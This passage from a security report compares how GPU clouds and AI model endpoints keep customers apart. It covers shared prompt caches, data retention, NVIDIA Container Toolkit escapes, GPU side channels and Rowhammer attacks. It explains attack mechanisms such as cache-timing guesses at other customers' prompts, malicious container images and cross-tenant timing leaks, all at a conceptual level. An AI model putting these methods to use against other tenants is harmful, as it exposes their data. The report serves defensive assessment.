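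A server normally contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can restart the machine and control how it boots. Whoever controls the BMC has power over everything that runs above it. Lambda's Bare Metal Instances have no hypervisor, but Lambda still operates the BMC and the DPU, which also supplies the disk that the server boots from, so Lambda's staff keep control beneath the customer's operating system. Lambda gives customers access to the server's TPM, a security chip they can use for attestation. On Private Cloud, customers can also choose a support plan under which Lambda keeps no remote access after handing over the cluster.

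**Reuse of the server.** A customer with a whole server may be able to change its firmware, the built-in software on its motherboard and cards, and such a change could survive a new operating system. Fly.io had the same concern about passthrough GPUs. Lambda says it wipes the drives at the end of a Private Cloud contract to the "purge" level of NIST 800-88, a US government standard. It also says it installs the latest validated firmware when it deploys servers, but it does not specify whether it reinstalls the firmware between customers. For ordinary instances, according to the forum reply, Lambda deletes "all data" when an instance ends. That could include GPU memory, though the reply doesn't mention it.

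CoreWeave does not explain in its descriptions of its security what it clears or checks between customers. According to SemiAnalysis, virtual machines are quicker to start and stop than bare-metal machines because the underlying operating system need not change between tenants, and CoreWeave built its own software to manage its bare-metal machines. CoreWeave's servers boot over the network using the DPU, so a new customer probably gets a fresh operating system, but it is unclear what happens to the firmware.

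Carp's account of Crusoe's AMD GPUs shows that even resetting a GPU can be difficult. When the host prepared a GPU for passthrough, it sent a reset signal that knocked the GPU offline. AMD and Crusoe took months to fix this and related problems by changing the host's kernel, the server's BIOS, the GPU's firmware and Cloud Hypervisor. Carp discusses the reset as an obstacle to starting VMs and does not say whether Crusoe uses it to clear the previous customer's data.

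### Does anyone divide a GPU between customers?

| Product | Other customers on the same server | GPU divided between customers at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Runpod Pods | Possible (stated) | No (stated) |
| Runpod Serverless | Possible (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Vast.ai | Possible (stated) | Undisclosed in its security articles |
| Crusoe virtual machines | Possible on small sizes (inferred) | No (stated: full passthrough) |
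| Nebius virtual machines | Possible on small sizes (inferred) | No (inferred from whole-GPU sizes) |
| CoreWeave Kubernetes | No (stated) | No (follows from single-tenant servers) |
| Lambda instances | Undisclosed | No (stated by staff) |
| Lambda 1-Click Clusters | Only on management servers (stated) | No (stated) |
| Lambda Superclusters | No (stated) | No (stated) |

Vast.ai is the only one of these companies whose statements and published sizes don't establish whether each customer gets a whole GPU. It writes about customers renting "GPUs", which suggests whole chips, but the container boundary it describes would be the same if customers shared a chip. The host owner also controls the GPU's settings, so even a clear rule from Vast.ai would depend on owners following it or on the platform checking.

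Some of these clouds have fractional GPUs, but the customer creates them. NVIDIA, for example, tested its Run:ai software on Nebius by splitting dedicated GPUs among several language models. Only one Nebius customer used those GPUs, as is the case when a customer turns on sharing in Kubernetes.

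## Model endpoints: customers who share one running model

A customer who only wants answers from a model can call a model endpoint instead of renting a GPU. Together AI, a company that hosts openly available models, calls this "serverless" inference and charges most language-model customers per token, with no minimum and nothing to set up. It also offers dedicated endpoints, which run a model on GPUs reserved for one customer. It bills these by the minute while they run, regardless of how many requests arrive.

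Cloud Run and Modal use the word "serverless" too, but they run the customer's own container. At a model endpoint, the provider writes and operates the software, so a hostile customer can only send text and observe what comes back. They cannot try out commands on a GPU driver or alter firmware, which removes most of the attacks that worried Fly.io and the gVisor developers. But only the model server, the program that answers everyone's requests, keeps customers apart.

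In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model endpoint service, each AWS Region has one "Model Deployment Account" for each company that supplies models, such as Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS created these accounts to keep suppliers away from customers' prompts. They do not separate customers from one another, because the same account serves everyone in a Region who uses a given supplier's models. AWS does not disclose in that document whether two customers' requests reach the same server, but its *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* refers to per-account quotas as a way to manage "fair-share access to shared resources".

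### The weights, the batch and the prompt cache

The weights are the least worrying thing that customers share, because answering a request does not change them. Microsoft calls its hosted models "stateless" for this reason. A customer's prompts could get into the weights only if someone trained the model on them, and other customers might then be able to extract the text. AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Together AI all rule out training on customers' prompts without permission. Together AI has a setting that gives this permission for a whole organisation, and it is off by default.

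Isolation within a batch is harder to assess. A GPU that worked on one request at a time would waste most of its capacity, so a model server normally gathers requests from many customers and computes the next token for all of them in one pass. The server must track which numbers belong to which customer. Even without an attacker, a bookkeeping error could give a customer words from someone else's answer or let a stranger's prompt influence the reply.

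The providers do not describe in their privacy documents how they batch requests, so the claim that customers share a batch is an inference from the price and from common practice. The providers are more open about competition for capacity. On one of Bedrock's two endpoints, AWS may briefly queue a request while other work finishes, and Together AI warns that response times vary with demand. A slow response shows that the service is busy but reveals very little about anyone's prompt.

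The prompt cache is the only shared part that several providers discuss as a security matter. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and refers back to them as it writes. According to OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, a prompt cache saves these states so that a later request with the same opening can skip the computation. Many requests begin identically, for example with several pages of instructions to a chatbot. Caching can cut the wait for the first token by as much as 80%, according to *Prompt caching* by Fireworks AI, another company that hosts open models.

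A shared cache would not directly show one customer's text to another, since it changes only the speed and price of a reply, not the answer. But someone who sends a guess and gets an unusually fast reply learns that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

How much an attacker could learn this way depends on how exact the guess has to be. In Azure's service, according to Microsoft, the cache applies only if the first 1,024 tokens are identical, and further matches count in steps of 128 tokens. Nobody could guess an unknown document of that length, but if customers shared a cache, an attacker who knew a long standard contract could fill in one name after another and see which version matched the cache. The attacker might not even need to time the responses, because each one includes the number of cached tokens. Separating caches between customers prevents this.

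### Whose requests share a cache

| Service | Cache separated by | How long cached data lasts | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Account | Typically 5 minutes to 1 hour, by model | Can avoid caching on GPT-5.6 and later |
| Azure | Subscription | Up to 1 hour in memory, up to 24 hours "extended" | Can choose the shorter period on GPT-5.4 and older, but cannot switch caching off |
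| Google Cloud | Project | Up to 24 hours | Can switch off durable storage or all caching |
| Fireworks AI, serverless | Account | Several minutes to several hours | Can add an isolation key |
| Together AI, serverless | Unclear | No fixed period | Cannot set the period |

Fireworks AI makes the most explicit promise. In December 2026, its documentation stated that serverless deployments keep separate caches for each account "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks". Few providers of fractional GPUs name both the attack and the isolation boundary this directly.

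Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, which covers the service formerly called Vertex AI, is almost as firm. It states that cached data is scoped to the customer's project and "never served to another project". AWS's product page *Amazon Bedrock prompt caching* states, "Your cache is specific to your account".

Microsoft promises not to share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions, but it states this only under the heading for in-memory caching. Models newer than GPT-5.4 do not support in-memory caching and always use extended caching, which moves the key-value states to storage on the GPU machine when memory fills up. Microsoft very likely applies the same rule to both kinds. It also makes a general promise that prompts are not available to other customers, although a hint from response times would arguably not make a prompt "available". Customers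 of the newest models should ask Microsoft to extend the promise about caches to them.

Together AI's overview of serverless inference describes the cache as "shared across the fleet" of Together AI's machines, and contrasts it with dedicated endpoints, where the cache covers only the customer's own replicas. Each customer's entries could still be kept separate within the fleet, so the overview does not establish whether one customer's request can match another's cached entries.

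All of these boundaries separate one paying customer from another. A software company that serves a thousand clients through one account gets one cache for all of them, so each client could in principle test guesses about the others. The company is then acting as a provider, like a Kubernetes customer who shares a node among outside users. Fireworks AI's dedicated deployments share one cache across all requests by default, which Fireworks says creates "a minor risk of a timing attack" if the deployment serves several tenants. The customer can prevent this by sending an isolation key with each request, since requests with different keys never share cached data. *Prefix caching*, from the machine learning tools company Weights & Biases, describes a similar setting called cache_salt.

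Microsoft offers Azure's similarly named prompt_cache_key to improve the cache hit rate by steering similar requests to the same machine. It does not present the key as a barrier between users. On Google Cloud, a company with a few large clients could give each its own project and rely on the documented boundary between projects.

### Who keeps the prompts, and who can read them

Separate caches keep customers out of each other's cached data. Other promises cover whether the provider stores prompts and whether its staff can read them, and several of these have changed recently.

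AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock does not store prompts or outputs and that its abuse detection involves no human access. AWS has since rebuilt Bedrock on an engine called Mantle, and says the design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". This is the strongest claim about staff access that any of the five providers makes for a model endpoint.

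However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, makes exceptions to that claim for particular models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS retains all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what an automated classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. These exceptions are probably compatible with "zero operator access", since the retained copies can sit outside the engine that answers requests. But a customer who knows only that phrase could wrongly assume that AWS staff never see traffic to those Claude models.

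Customers have to agree to this. AWS's *Data retention* says that Claude Fable 5 is unavailable until the customer selects a mode named "aws_review". An organisation can also forbid every mode except "none", in which case Bedrock blocks requests to any model that requires retention. Retention requirements vary by model. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts "none", so AWS does not retain its traffic whatever mode the customer has selected. One of AWS's two documents limits human review to flagged traffic, while the other says that AWS may review data "on any request".

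Microsoft may also review a sample of a customer's prompts and answers if its abuse monitoring detects signs of misuse. Software reviews the sample first, followed by authorised employees if necessary. Microsoft stores the prompts for human review separately for each customer resource, but the separation is "logical", meaning software enforces it. Approved customers can have this storage and the human review turned off.

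Microsoft's promises apply to what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's. Customers can also use Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. According to Microsoft documentation cited by Meyer (2026) in a Microsoft forum question, *What customer data is retained by Anthropic when using Claude Models*, Anthropic runs those models on infrastructure it manages. A customer who chooses a different model from the catalogue may therefore also be choosing a different operator.

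Google Cloud may log prompts to its own models to detect abuse, but logging for other companies' models is off by default. An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* promised that cached data stayed in memory and was never stored at rest. On supported models, Google Cloud now moves key-value states to encrypted durable storage by default when memory runs out. A customer who approved the service under the earlier wording would have to turn off durable caching to restore that treatment.

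An earlier edition of Together AI's *Privacy and security* stated that the company stored prompts and answers by default and might use them to improve its products. New organisations now start with zero data retention, so those that joined earlier should check their setting. Even with retention off, request content may pass through memory and temporary caches. Together AI also forwards prompts for some "passthrough" models to outside companies, which handle them under their own policies. Organisations with zero retention cannot use these models.

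Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* promises that prompts to open models exist only in volatile memory unless the customer opts in to logging. It says cached prompts remain there for "several minutes", but the company's caching guide allows for several hours. The Responses API, one of the ways to call the models, is an exception that is easy to miss. It stores conversations for 30 days unless the request turns storage off. Bedrock and Google Cloud have interfaces with the same default.

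Fireworks AI says that only a minimal subset of its personnel can reach production systems, and that it logs and reviews that access. A rule about who may look is a weaker protection than the one AWS claims, which is that there is no technical means of looking. "Zero retention" does not replace either protection, because a prompt that nobody stores must still be readable in memory while the model processes it. Encrypted inference with attestation addresses that problem.

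### Customers who bring their own weights

Endpoint customers have their own weights to protect if they upload a model or fine-tune one, which means training it further on their own data. These weights may be a complete set or an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights that modifies a base model. The most common type of adapter is LoRA.

Adapters suit shared servers because a provider can load the base model once, keep many customers' adapters beside it, and apply the right one to each request. Isolation then depends on the server selecting the correct adapter. A mistake could give one customer answers shaped by another's training data, and anyone who could call another customer's adapter by name could use its abilities without copying the file.

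Together AI avoids this arrangement by running fine-tuned models and uploaded adapters on dedicated GPUs. A customer can attach several adapters to its own deployment and choose among them for each request. According to Together AI's *Send requests*, a request names the project, the endpoint and then the adapter. Because the GPUs are dedicated, the customer pays by the minute, as with any rented GPU.

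Azure offers both arrangements, at least in its older "classic" portal. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes "managed compute", which places the weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. Customers can instead choose a serverless deployment, paid by the token. A fine-tuned model deployed that way is "available exclusively for your use", and nobody can download it. These promises cover who can call the model and who can obtain the file, but not whether the weights share a GPU, or a server program, with other customers' models.

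Microsoft promises to encrypt fine-tuned Azure Direct Models at rest only "when not deployed for inferencing". The promise covers the stored file but not the copy answering requests, so a model in use is exposed to the operator in much the same way as weights on a rented GPU.

Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of personal study notes rather than an AWS document, describes a fine-tuned Bedrock model as a private copy that only the customer's account can call until the customer shares it. This again covers access but not whether customers share hardware. AWS copies its suppliers' training and inference software into the deployment accounts that all customers share, so fine-tuning jobs probably run there too.

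Fireworks AI promises that dedicated workloads run in "logically isolated environments" that prevent cross-customer access. "Logically" usually means software separates the customers, so a customer with valuable weights should ask whether "dedicated" extends to the GPU and its host machine.

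## Where the boundaries have failed or been tested

Researchers have escaped containers on commercial cloud services and reached other customers' data. They have also measured leaks between tenants of a partitioned GPU, but mostly on machines they controlled. Containers therefore have the worse record, partly because they have received more scrutiny. Many security companies look for container escapes, which are ordinary software bugs, while attacking a partitioned GPU requires reverse-engineering undocumented hardware.

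### The software between a container and its GPU

A container cannot use a GPU on its own because the driver runs on the host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the GPU and the driver's libraries available inside each new container. According to Wiz, a cloud security company that has examined the toolkit repeatedly, this work happens on the host, before key restrictions on the container take effect. The toolkit also handles files from the container image, which the customer supplies. If it handles them carelessly, those files can influence what a privileged program does on the host.

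Wiz has found two serious mistakes of this kind. The first is listed as CVE-2024-0132 in a public catalogue of security flaws. The toolkit checked a location in the container's files before using it, and a malicious image could change where that location led between the two steps. This made the host's whole file system appear inside the container. Wiz could only read it at first, but that was enough to reach the host's container software and take over the machine.

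Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the other, CVE-2025-23266, which was simpler to exploit. A privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container image, which let customers make it run their own code. The malicious image needed only three lines of instructions. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July.

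| Flaw | Public since | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.17.4, after an incomplete first patch |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Prompt patching did not fully solve the 2024 problem. In an alert of 3 October 2024, *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told administrators to update immediately. But NVIDIA's security team found that the first patch could be bypassed, and the bypass was assigned CVE-2025-23359. Wiz held back the technical details until a complete fix was available. Some operators had avoided the 2024 flaw by attaching GPUs through the newer Container Device Interface, but that method was vulnerable to the 2025 flaw in toolkit versions before 1.17.5.

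Like the 2024 flaw, the 2026 flaw is a gap between checking something and using it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, an attacker might run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for the 2025 flaw, and rates the attack as difficult. OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, had found no reports of exploitation by 13 November 2026, but cautions that this is not evidence of safety.

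### Why one flaw defeats a plain container

A container is an ordinary program that the host's kernel restricts, for example by limiting which files it can see. An attacker who gains full administrator rights on the host is free of those restrictions and can read the files and memory of every other container on the machine, much as the owner of a marketplace machine can. Having a whole GPU doesn't protect the victim, because the attack does not go through the chip.

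The services most at risk are therefore those that separate customers on the same host only by containers. Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable at several cloud providers, which it did not name. In some cases, an attacker could have compromised an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. Runpod and Vast.ai both document a container-only boundary between customers, but nothing Wiz has published shows that either was vulnerable.

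Wiz (2024) reports that AWS acknowledged the 2024 flaw in Amazon EKS and Bottlerocket and released patched versions of both. An EKS node normally belongs to a single AWS customer, so an escape would endanger that customer's other users but not other AWS customers. The flaw was most serious for EKS customers who ran strangers' containers on shared nodes.

In July 2025, Wiz wrote that similar container escapes had also given it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and at DigitalOcean, a general cloud provider. It refers to its research on Hugging Face, SAP, Alibaba Cloud, IBM and Azure as documenting similar issues. Companies that host models are natural targets because an uploaded model can include code that the provider then runs. Customers who can only send text to a model endpoint can't upload code this way, but this protects other customers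 much less if the provider runs the endpoint on the same hosts as customers' own containers.

Researchers demonstrated these flaws, and Wiz does not report that a malicious customer used any of them against another, although a careful attacker might have left little evidence. Wiz sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings, such as its headline that the 2024 flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. But its technical claims are well supported, because NVIDIA confirmed and fixed the flaws.

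### What a sandbox changes

gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in place of the host's kernel, did not fully stop the 2024 attack. Wiz confirmed that host files and directories could still appear inside a gVisor sandbox, potentially leading to an escape. The toolkit had done its work outside the sandbox, so limiting what the customer's program could do afterwards came too late. gVisor did make the next step harder, since Wiz's method of taking over the host did not work unchanged on some Linux distributions.

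This weakens the case for relying on gVisor alone, though gVisor still offers more protection than a plain container. Whether a gVisor-based service such as Modal was exposed depends on how it attaches GPUs and when it updated the toolkit. Cloud Run has a second, hardware-backed layer around each instance, which may have limited the damage if the same flaw was present there.

A virtual machine with its own GPU provides stronger isolation because the toolkit and driver both run inside the customer's VM, so an attacker who escapes the container needs a second flaw to get out of the VM. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind in any multi-tenant service and advises against relying on containers alone.

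Some providers had not followed this advice by the summer of 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, covers container escapes at "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. According to a summary by Hedgehog, which sells networking for such clouds, SemiAnalysis reproduced CVE-2025-23266 on a live provider's infrastructure and gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted the container. NVIDIA had published the fix about a year earlier. The escape would have exposed every customer in that VM, or just one if the provider gave each customer a separate VM.

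According to vCluster, at least one provider used vCluster's software to place different customers on the same Kubernetes nodes. vCluster also sells a version with private nodes and recommends it for separating tenants, so the company has an interest in the comparison. It adds that SemiAnalysis raised the same objection in March 2025 to CoreWeave Classic, which gave each tenant a namespace on a shared cluster. CoreWeave now promises that every node of its Kubernetes service has a single tenant, which removes the problem.

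### What stays on a GPU after a customer leaves

Public research on data left behind in GPUs goes back to at least 2014. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from that year that recovered web pages from what a browser had left in GPU memory. The best-known recent case is *LeftoverLocals* (2024), which concerned local memory, a small, fast store shared by a group of GPU threads. On vulnerable chips, one program could read what another had left there, including enough to reconstruct a language model's answers. AMD and Apple were among the affected manufacturers, but NVIDIA's GPUs were not vulnerable.

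The study's proposed fix requires the GPU to clear local memory in the same step as the work, so that nothing can run in between. One existing approach instead wiped the memory with a separate small program after each piece of work, and an attacker's program could get into the queue before the wipe and read the data. A promise to clear memory therefore needs to be precise, because a provider using the separate program could truthfully make it and still leave data exposed.

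*LeftoverLocals* treated virtual GPUs as safe, describing them as physically partitioned so that users do not share local memory. That description fits a MIG-backed vGPU much better than a time-sliced one, where VMs take turns on the same compute units. The safety of time-slicing depends on what the chip or its software clears at each switch, and Jin and colleagues' experiments, described below, show that not everything is cleared.

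Other state can persist even when a program's data is gone. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. Its hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of the host's memory and moves a page into GPU memory after 256 reads. They read a page 128 times, ended the program, restarted it and read the page another 128 times. If the GPU had been idle in between, the count restarted from zero. If another program had kept the GPU in use, the page moved, so the count had survived the end of the program.

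A count of memory reads is much less sensitive than a prompt, but the result shows that a chip can reset itself after being completely idle without resetting when one program replaces another. A whole GPU that a serverless provider passes from one customer to the next is probably idle at some point, which would allow a reset. On a divided or time-sliced GPU, co-tenants may keep the chip busy for days, which would prevent one.

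None of these studies recovered a previous customer's data from a commercial GPU cloud, so they do not show that providers fail to clear GPU memory. The public promises do not show that providers clear it, either. Lambda's wiping standard covers drives, and neither its statement that it deletes "all data" nor Cloud Run's promise of a clean slate mentions GPU memory.

### Flaws in the vGPU manager

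All vGPUs on a chip depend on NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which, like the Container Toolkit, is privileged software that serves every tenant. A flaw in it could undermine a partition even when the hardware enforces that partition correctly.

NVIDIA regularly has to fix such flaws. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists several from one month. The least serious could stop the software from working (denial of service). CVE-2026-24187 could also let an attacker run code, gain privileges, and read or change data. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200*, another memory error in the manager could have the same consequences. A third flaw, CVE-2026-24201, could expose or alter data, and GCVE (2026) reports that it affected every version through the March 2026 release.

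These entries describe possible consequences and do not document an attack by one cloud customer on another. Most refer to "an attacker" without specifying whether that person could start from inside a customer's VM. An August 2025 entry is clearer on this point, describing a flaw, CVE-2025-23285, that let a guest VM access global resources and could lead to denial of service (GCVE, 2025).

MIG's management software has also had flaws. Cybersecurity Help describes CVE-2026-24197, which could corrupt data or hang the system while someone was reconfiguring the partitions. Customers don't have permission to change the partitions on Azure's RTX PRO 6000 machines, which should make the flaw harder to trigger there.

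These flaws alone do not make vGPUs a poor boundary, since any complex hypervisor software needs regular patches, but they do limit what "hardware-backed" can mean. On a fractional VM from Azure or Google Cloud, the hardware controls which memory each VM can reach, but software on the host sets up those controls. The customer depends on the provider to update that software and cannot see the hypervisor it runs on.

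### Watching a neighbour on a time-sliced vGPU

Side-channel attacks do not read another tenant's memory, but they can still reveal what that tenant is doing.

Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, tested the arrangement that Azure sells as NVads A10 v5. Their attack uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store where the chip keeps recently used memory addresses for quick lookup. The attacker's VM fills the TLB with its own entries and waits while the victim's VM takes its turn. On its next turn, the attacker's VM times its memory accesses, and the slow ones reveal which entries the victim displaced.

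This works because the TLB keeps its contents when the GPU switches from one VM to another. The attacker needs about 0.1 milliseconds to check the whole TLB and prepare for the next round, well within each VM's turn, which lasted at least one millisecond. In one test, the attacker identified which web page a virtual desktop user was viewing with up to 91% accuracy. In another, the attacker found opponents hiding behind walls in the game Counter-Strike 2.

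The researchers ran the attack on their own Dell server, not in a commercial cloud. They copied one of Azure's GPU sizes, a third of an A10 with 8 GB of memory, and used NVIDIA's default scheduler. They assumed that the attacker already shared a chip with the victim, which an attacker on Azure would first have to achieve. Azure's hosts may also differ from the test server in ways that affect the attack.

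NVIDIA decided that the behaviour was not a bug and lifted its request for confidentiality in March 2025. It added that newer GPU architectures would have better TLB isolation, but did not commit to changing the A10. The decision matters to customers mainly because it makes a patch unlikely.

Jin and colleagues exploited state left on the GPU between tenants' turns. Their result is relevant to G6f, AWS's fractional L4, because AWS has promised to clear such state from processors but not from the GPU. They did not test the L4, which belongs to a newer generation than the A10, so it is unknown whether the L4 is vulnerable. AWS could settle the question by extending its promise to the GPU.

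Virtual desktop users have the most reason to worry, because the pages someone visits can be sensitive information in themselves. For a company serving a language model on a slice of an A10, the published attack reveals patterns of activity, but recovering the model's weights or the text of a prompt would be much harder.

### Watching a neighbour through MIG

MIG is meant to separate tenants more strictly than time-slicing does. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found that the cache partition on NVIDIA's H100 stops a program in one instance from pushing another instance's data out of the cache, as advertised. But they also found that a memory barrier in one instance slightly slows a certain kind of memory read in the others. A memory barrier is an instruction that forces earlier memory operations to finish before later ones.

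Launching a program on the GPU triggers such a barrier, and running a language model launches small GPU programs in rapid succession. An attacker who repeatedly times that kind of read can therefore detect the rhythm of a neighbour's launches. The researchers recorded this rhythm for 20 language models, with 300 recordings of three seconds each, and trained a classifier that identified the model with an average accuracy of about 94%.

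The rhythm also changes when a model moves from reading the prompt to writing the answer, and a longer answer takes longer to write. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, the researchers could determine the exact length of 97.4% of answers between 30 and 100 tokens long. This worked only when the server handled one request at a time. With several prompts in a batch, an attacker could see a set of answer lengths but couldn't reliably match them to prompts.

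The researchers ran the experiments only on their own machines. Other tenants' work adds noise, but the signal remained usable with two other busy programs on the chip. The H200 behaved like the H100. The older A100 and A30 isolated customers better against this effect, because launching a program did not trigger the barrier. Spying on a neighbour therefore failed on those chips, although two cooperating programs could still use the effect to communicate.

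The reverse is true of the TLB. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that MIG on Ampere chips did not divide it, and NVIDIA says it closed that leak in the next generation, Hopper. NVIDIA also told the researchers that Blackwell chips isolate MIG instances better and so weaken the barrier attack, but it gave no details of a fix for Hopper. A result for one generation, good or bad, may therefore not hold for the next. According to NVIDIA's documentation, confidential computing on Hopper mitigates cache side channels, but the researchers could not test this with MIG because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver.

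*PAGE404* found two further leaks across MIG instances on the GH200, which contains a Hopper GPU. One comes from the counters described earlier, because tenants in different instances compete for the 256 available on the entire GPU. The other comes from the driver, which moves pages for all tenants and takes longer when one of them keeps it busy. An attacker could use these delays to estimate how many tokens a neighbour's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Some information also leaked from tenants using only the CPU, because their memory operations delayed the driver too.

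The tenants in this experiment ran in containers because NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support the GH200's Arm processor, so they shared a driver, as Pods on a Kubernetes node do. The researchers ran the attacks on CloudLab, an academic research testbed, and used machines rented from Lambda to study how the hardware works. They did not attack other users of either service.

NVIDIA answered that it does not consider this a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and pointed out that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. They seem right about the mechanism, since the counters and the driver are shared across the whole GPU. NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse is also fair.

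Both studies also report covert channels, in which malicious code already inside the victim's container sends data to a program in another instance. The channel in *PAGE404* reached about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, copying one gigabyte of model weights would take about eleven days, so the channel would be far more useful for stealing a password or an encryption key.

### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

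Rowhammer is a more direct threat. GPU memory stores bits as electrical charges in rows of cells, and repeatedly reading some rows can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit flips. An attacker can use this to change data they don't have permission to write.

*GPUHammer* (2025) found eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000 in a workstation, but none on a cloud A100 or a laptop GPU. *GPUBreach* (2026) used similar flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record which memory belongs to which program. This could give an attacker access to all of the GPU's memory, including another user's model weights, and potentially control of the whole machine.

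Both attacks relied on error-correcting code (ECC) being turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, and that defence worked until *GPUThor*. Lin and colleagues disturbed the targeted rows much more intensively and caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with ECC off. On the A6000, the figure was about 114,000, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*.

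When an attack flips many bits in GPU memory, two or three sometimes fall in the same small block, causing an error that ECC can't correct. Lin and colleagues caused an average of one such error per hour on an A6000 with ECC on. Each one stops all work on the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The team also gained administrator rights with ECC on, because the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to shut down after detecting an error, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time.

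The researchers rented three of the four GPUs, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a cloud whose customers cannot turn on ECC. They therefore caused bit flips on commercial cloud hardware, but showed the attacks that defeat ECC only on the A6000. They did not attack another customer in either case. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August, and the researchers planned to publish the attack code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a computing consortium for researchers, passed on NVIDIA's guidance and noted that the attack had no CVE number.

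The implications are clearest for plain time-slicing, where tenants share the GPU's memory and driver. Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who shares a time-sliced cloud GPU with the victim. Their attack is concrete evidence for Google Cloud's advice that such tenants must trust each other.

It is unclear whether Rowhammer attacks work on fractional VMs. *GPUBreach* excluded vGPUs and MIG because they are mainly used on server GPUs with HBM memory, on which nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack. But that reason does not apply to two of the most widely available fractional products, Azure's A10 and AWS's L4. Both are server GPUs with GDDR6, the memory used in all four GPUs that *GPUThor* attacked, and the A10 is also from the same generation as those four. None of these studies tested either chip, and vGPU software may prevent the attack or make it much harder. AWS and Microsoft should publicly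 address whether these products are vulnerable.

### Separate GPUs in one server

Information can also leak between customers who each have a whole GPU. *NVBleed* (Zhang and Marquez, 2025) shows that one virtual machine (VM) on Google Cloud can detect another's NVLink activity. This is the clearest demonstration in a commercial cloud of a leak between VMs with separate GPUs. In the main cross-VM test, the attack identified what someone was rendering in the 3D program Blender, with scores above 88% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications.

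The result supports Red Hat's warning that operators must partition these links, which matters at Nebius and other clouds where different customers can rent neighbouring GPUs. But partitioning may not remove every path. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between separate GPUs through their shared host's memory system.

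Networks between servers depend on correct configuration as well. According to Hedgehog, SemiAnalysis found providers that had misconfigured the security keys of their InfiniBand networks. At one, a single tenant could see 532 hostnames and endpoints. Seeing these names is not the same as having access to data, but Nebius and others rely on such keys to separate customers' clusters, and a provider that uses them may not have set them correctly.

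### What outside reviewers examined

AWS commissioned the consulting firm NCC Group to review the design of Nitro, the system on which AWS runs its virtual machines. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes the 2023 review's conclusion that NCC Group "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's security claims.

Liguori lists seven claims that NCC Group confirmed, all about AWS itself. For example, no employee can log in to a host, no administrative interface can reach customer content, and hosts run only signed software. These are valuable assurances against a dishonest AWS employee, but none concerns one customer attacking another. GPU sharing could hardly have been in scope, because AWS did not sell fractional GPUs until two years later. The review is therefore not an endorsement of how AWS divides the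 L4 among G6f customers.

SemiAnalysis covers far more companies. The second edition of its ClusterMAX rating, from November 2025, scored 84 GPU clouds and drew on a survey of more than 140 customers. Its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* lists ten criteria, and the company was retesting all providers for a third edition in 2026. Unlike NCC Group, SemiAnalysis tests live services as a customer would, which is how it found an unpatched toolkit.

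Its August 2026 article covers problems including container escapes, network policies, security keys and monitoring dashboards that serve several tenants, all of which concern hosts, clusters and networks. This focus suits the GPU specialists, which mostly rent out whole chips, but it gives little evidence of how well a divided chip separates customers. An overall rating based on ten criteria also doesn't show customers how a provider performed on isolation.

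### Which promises the evidence supports

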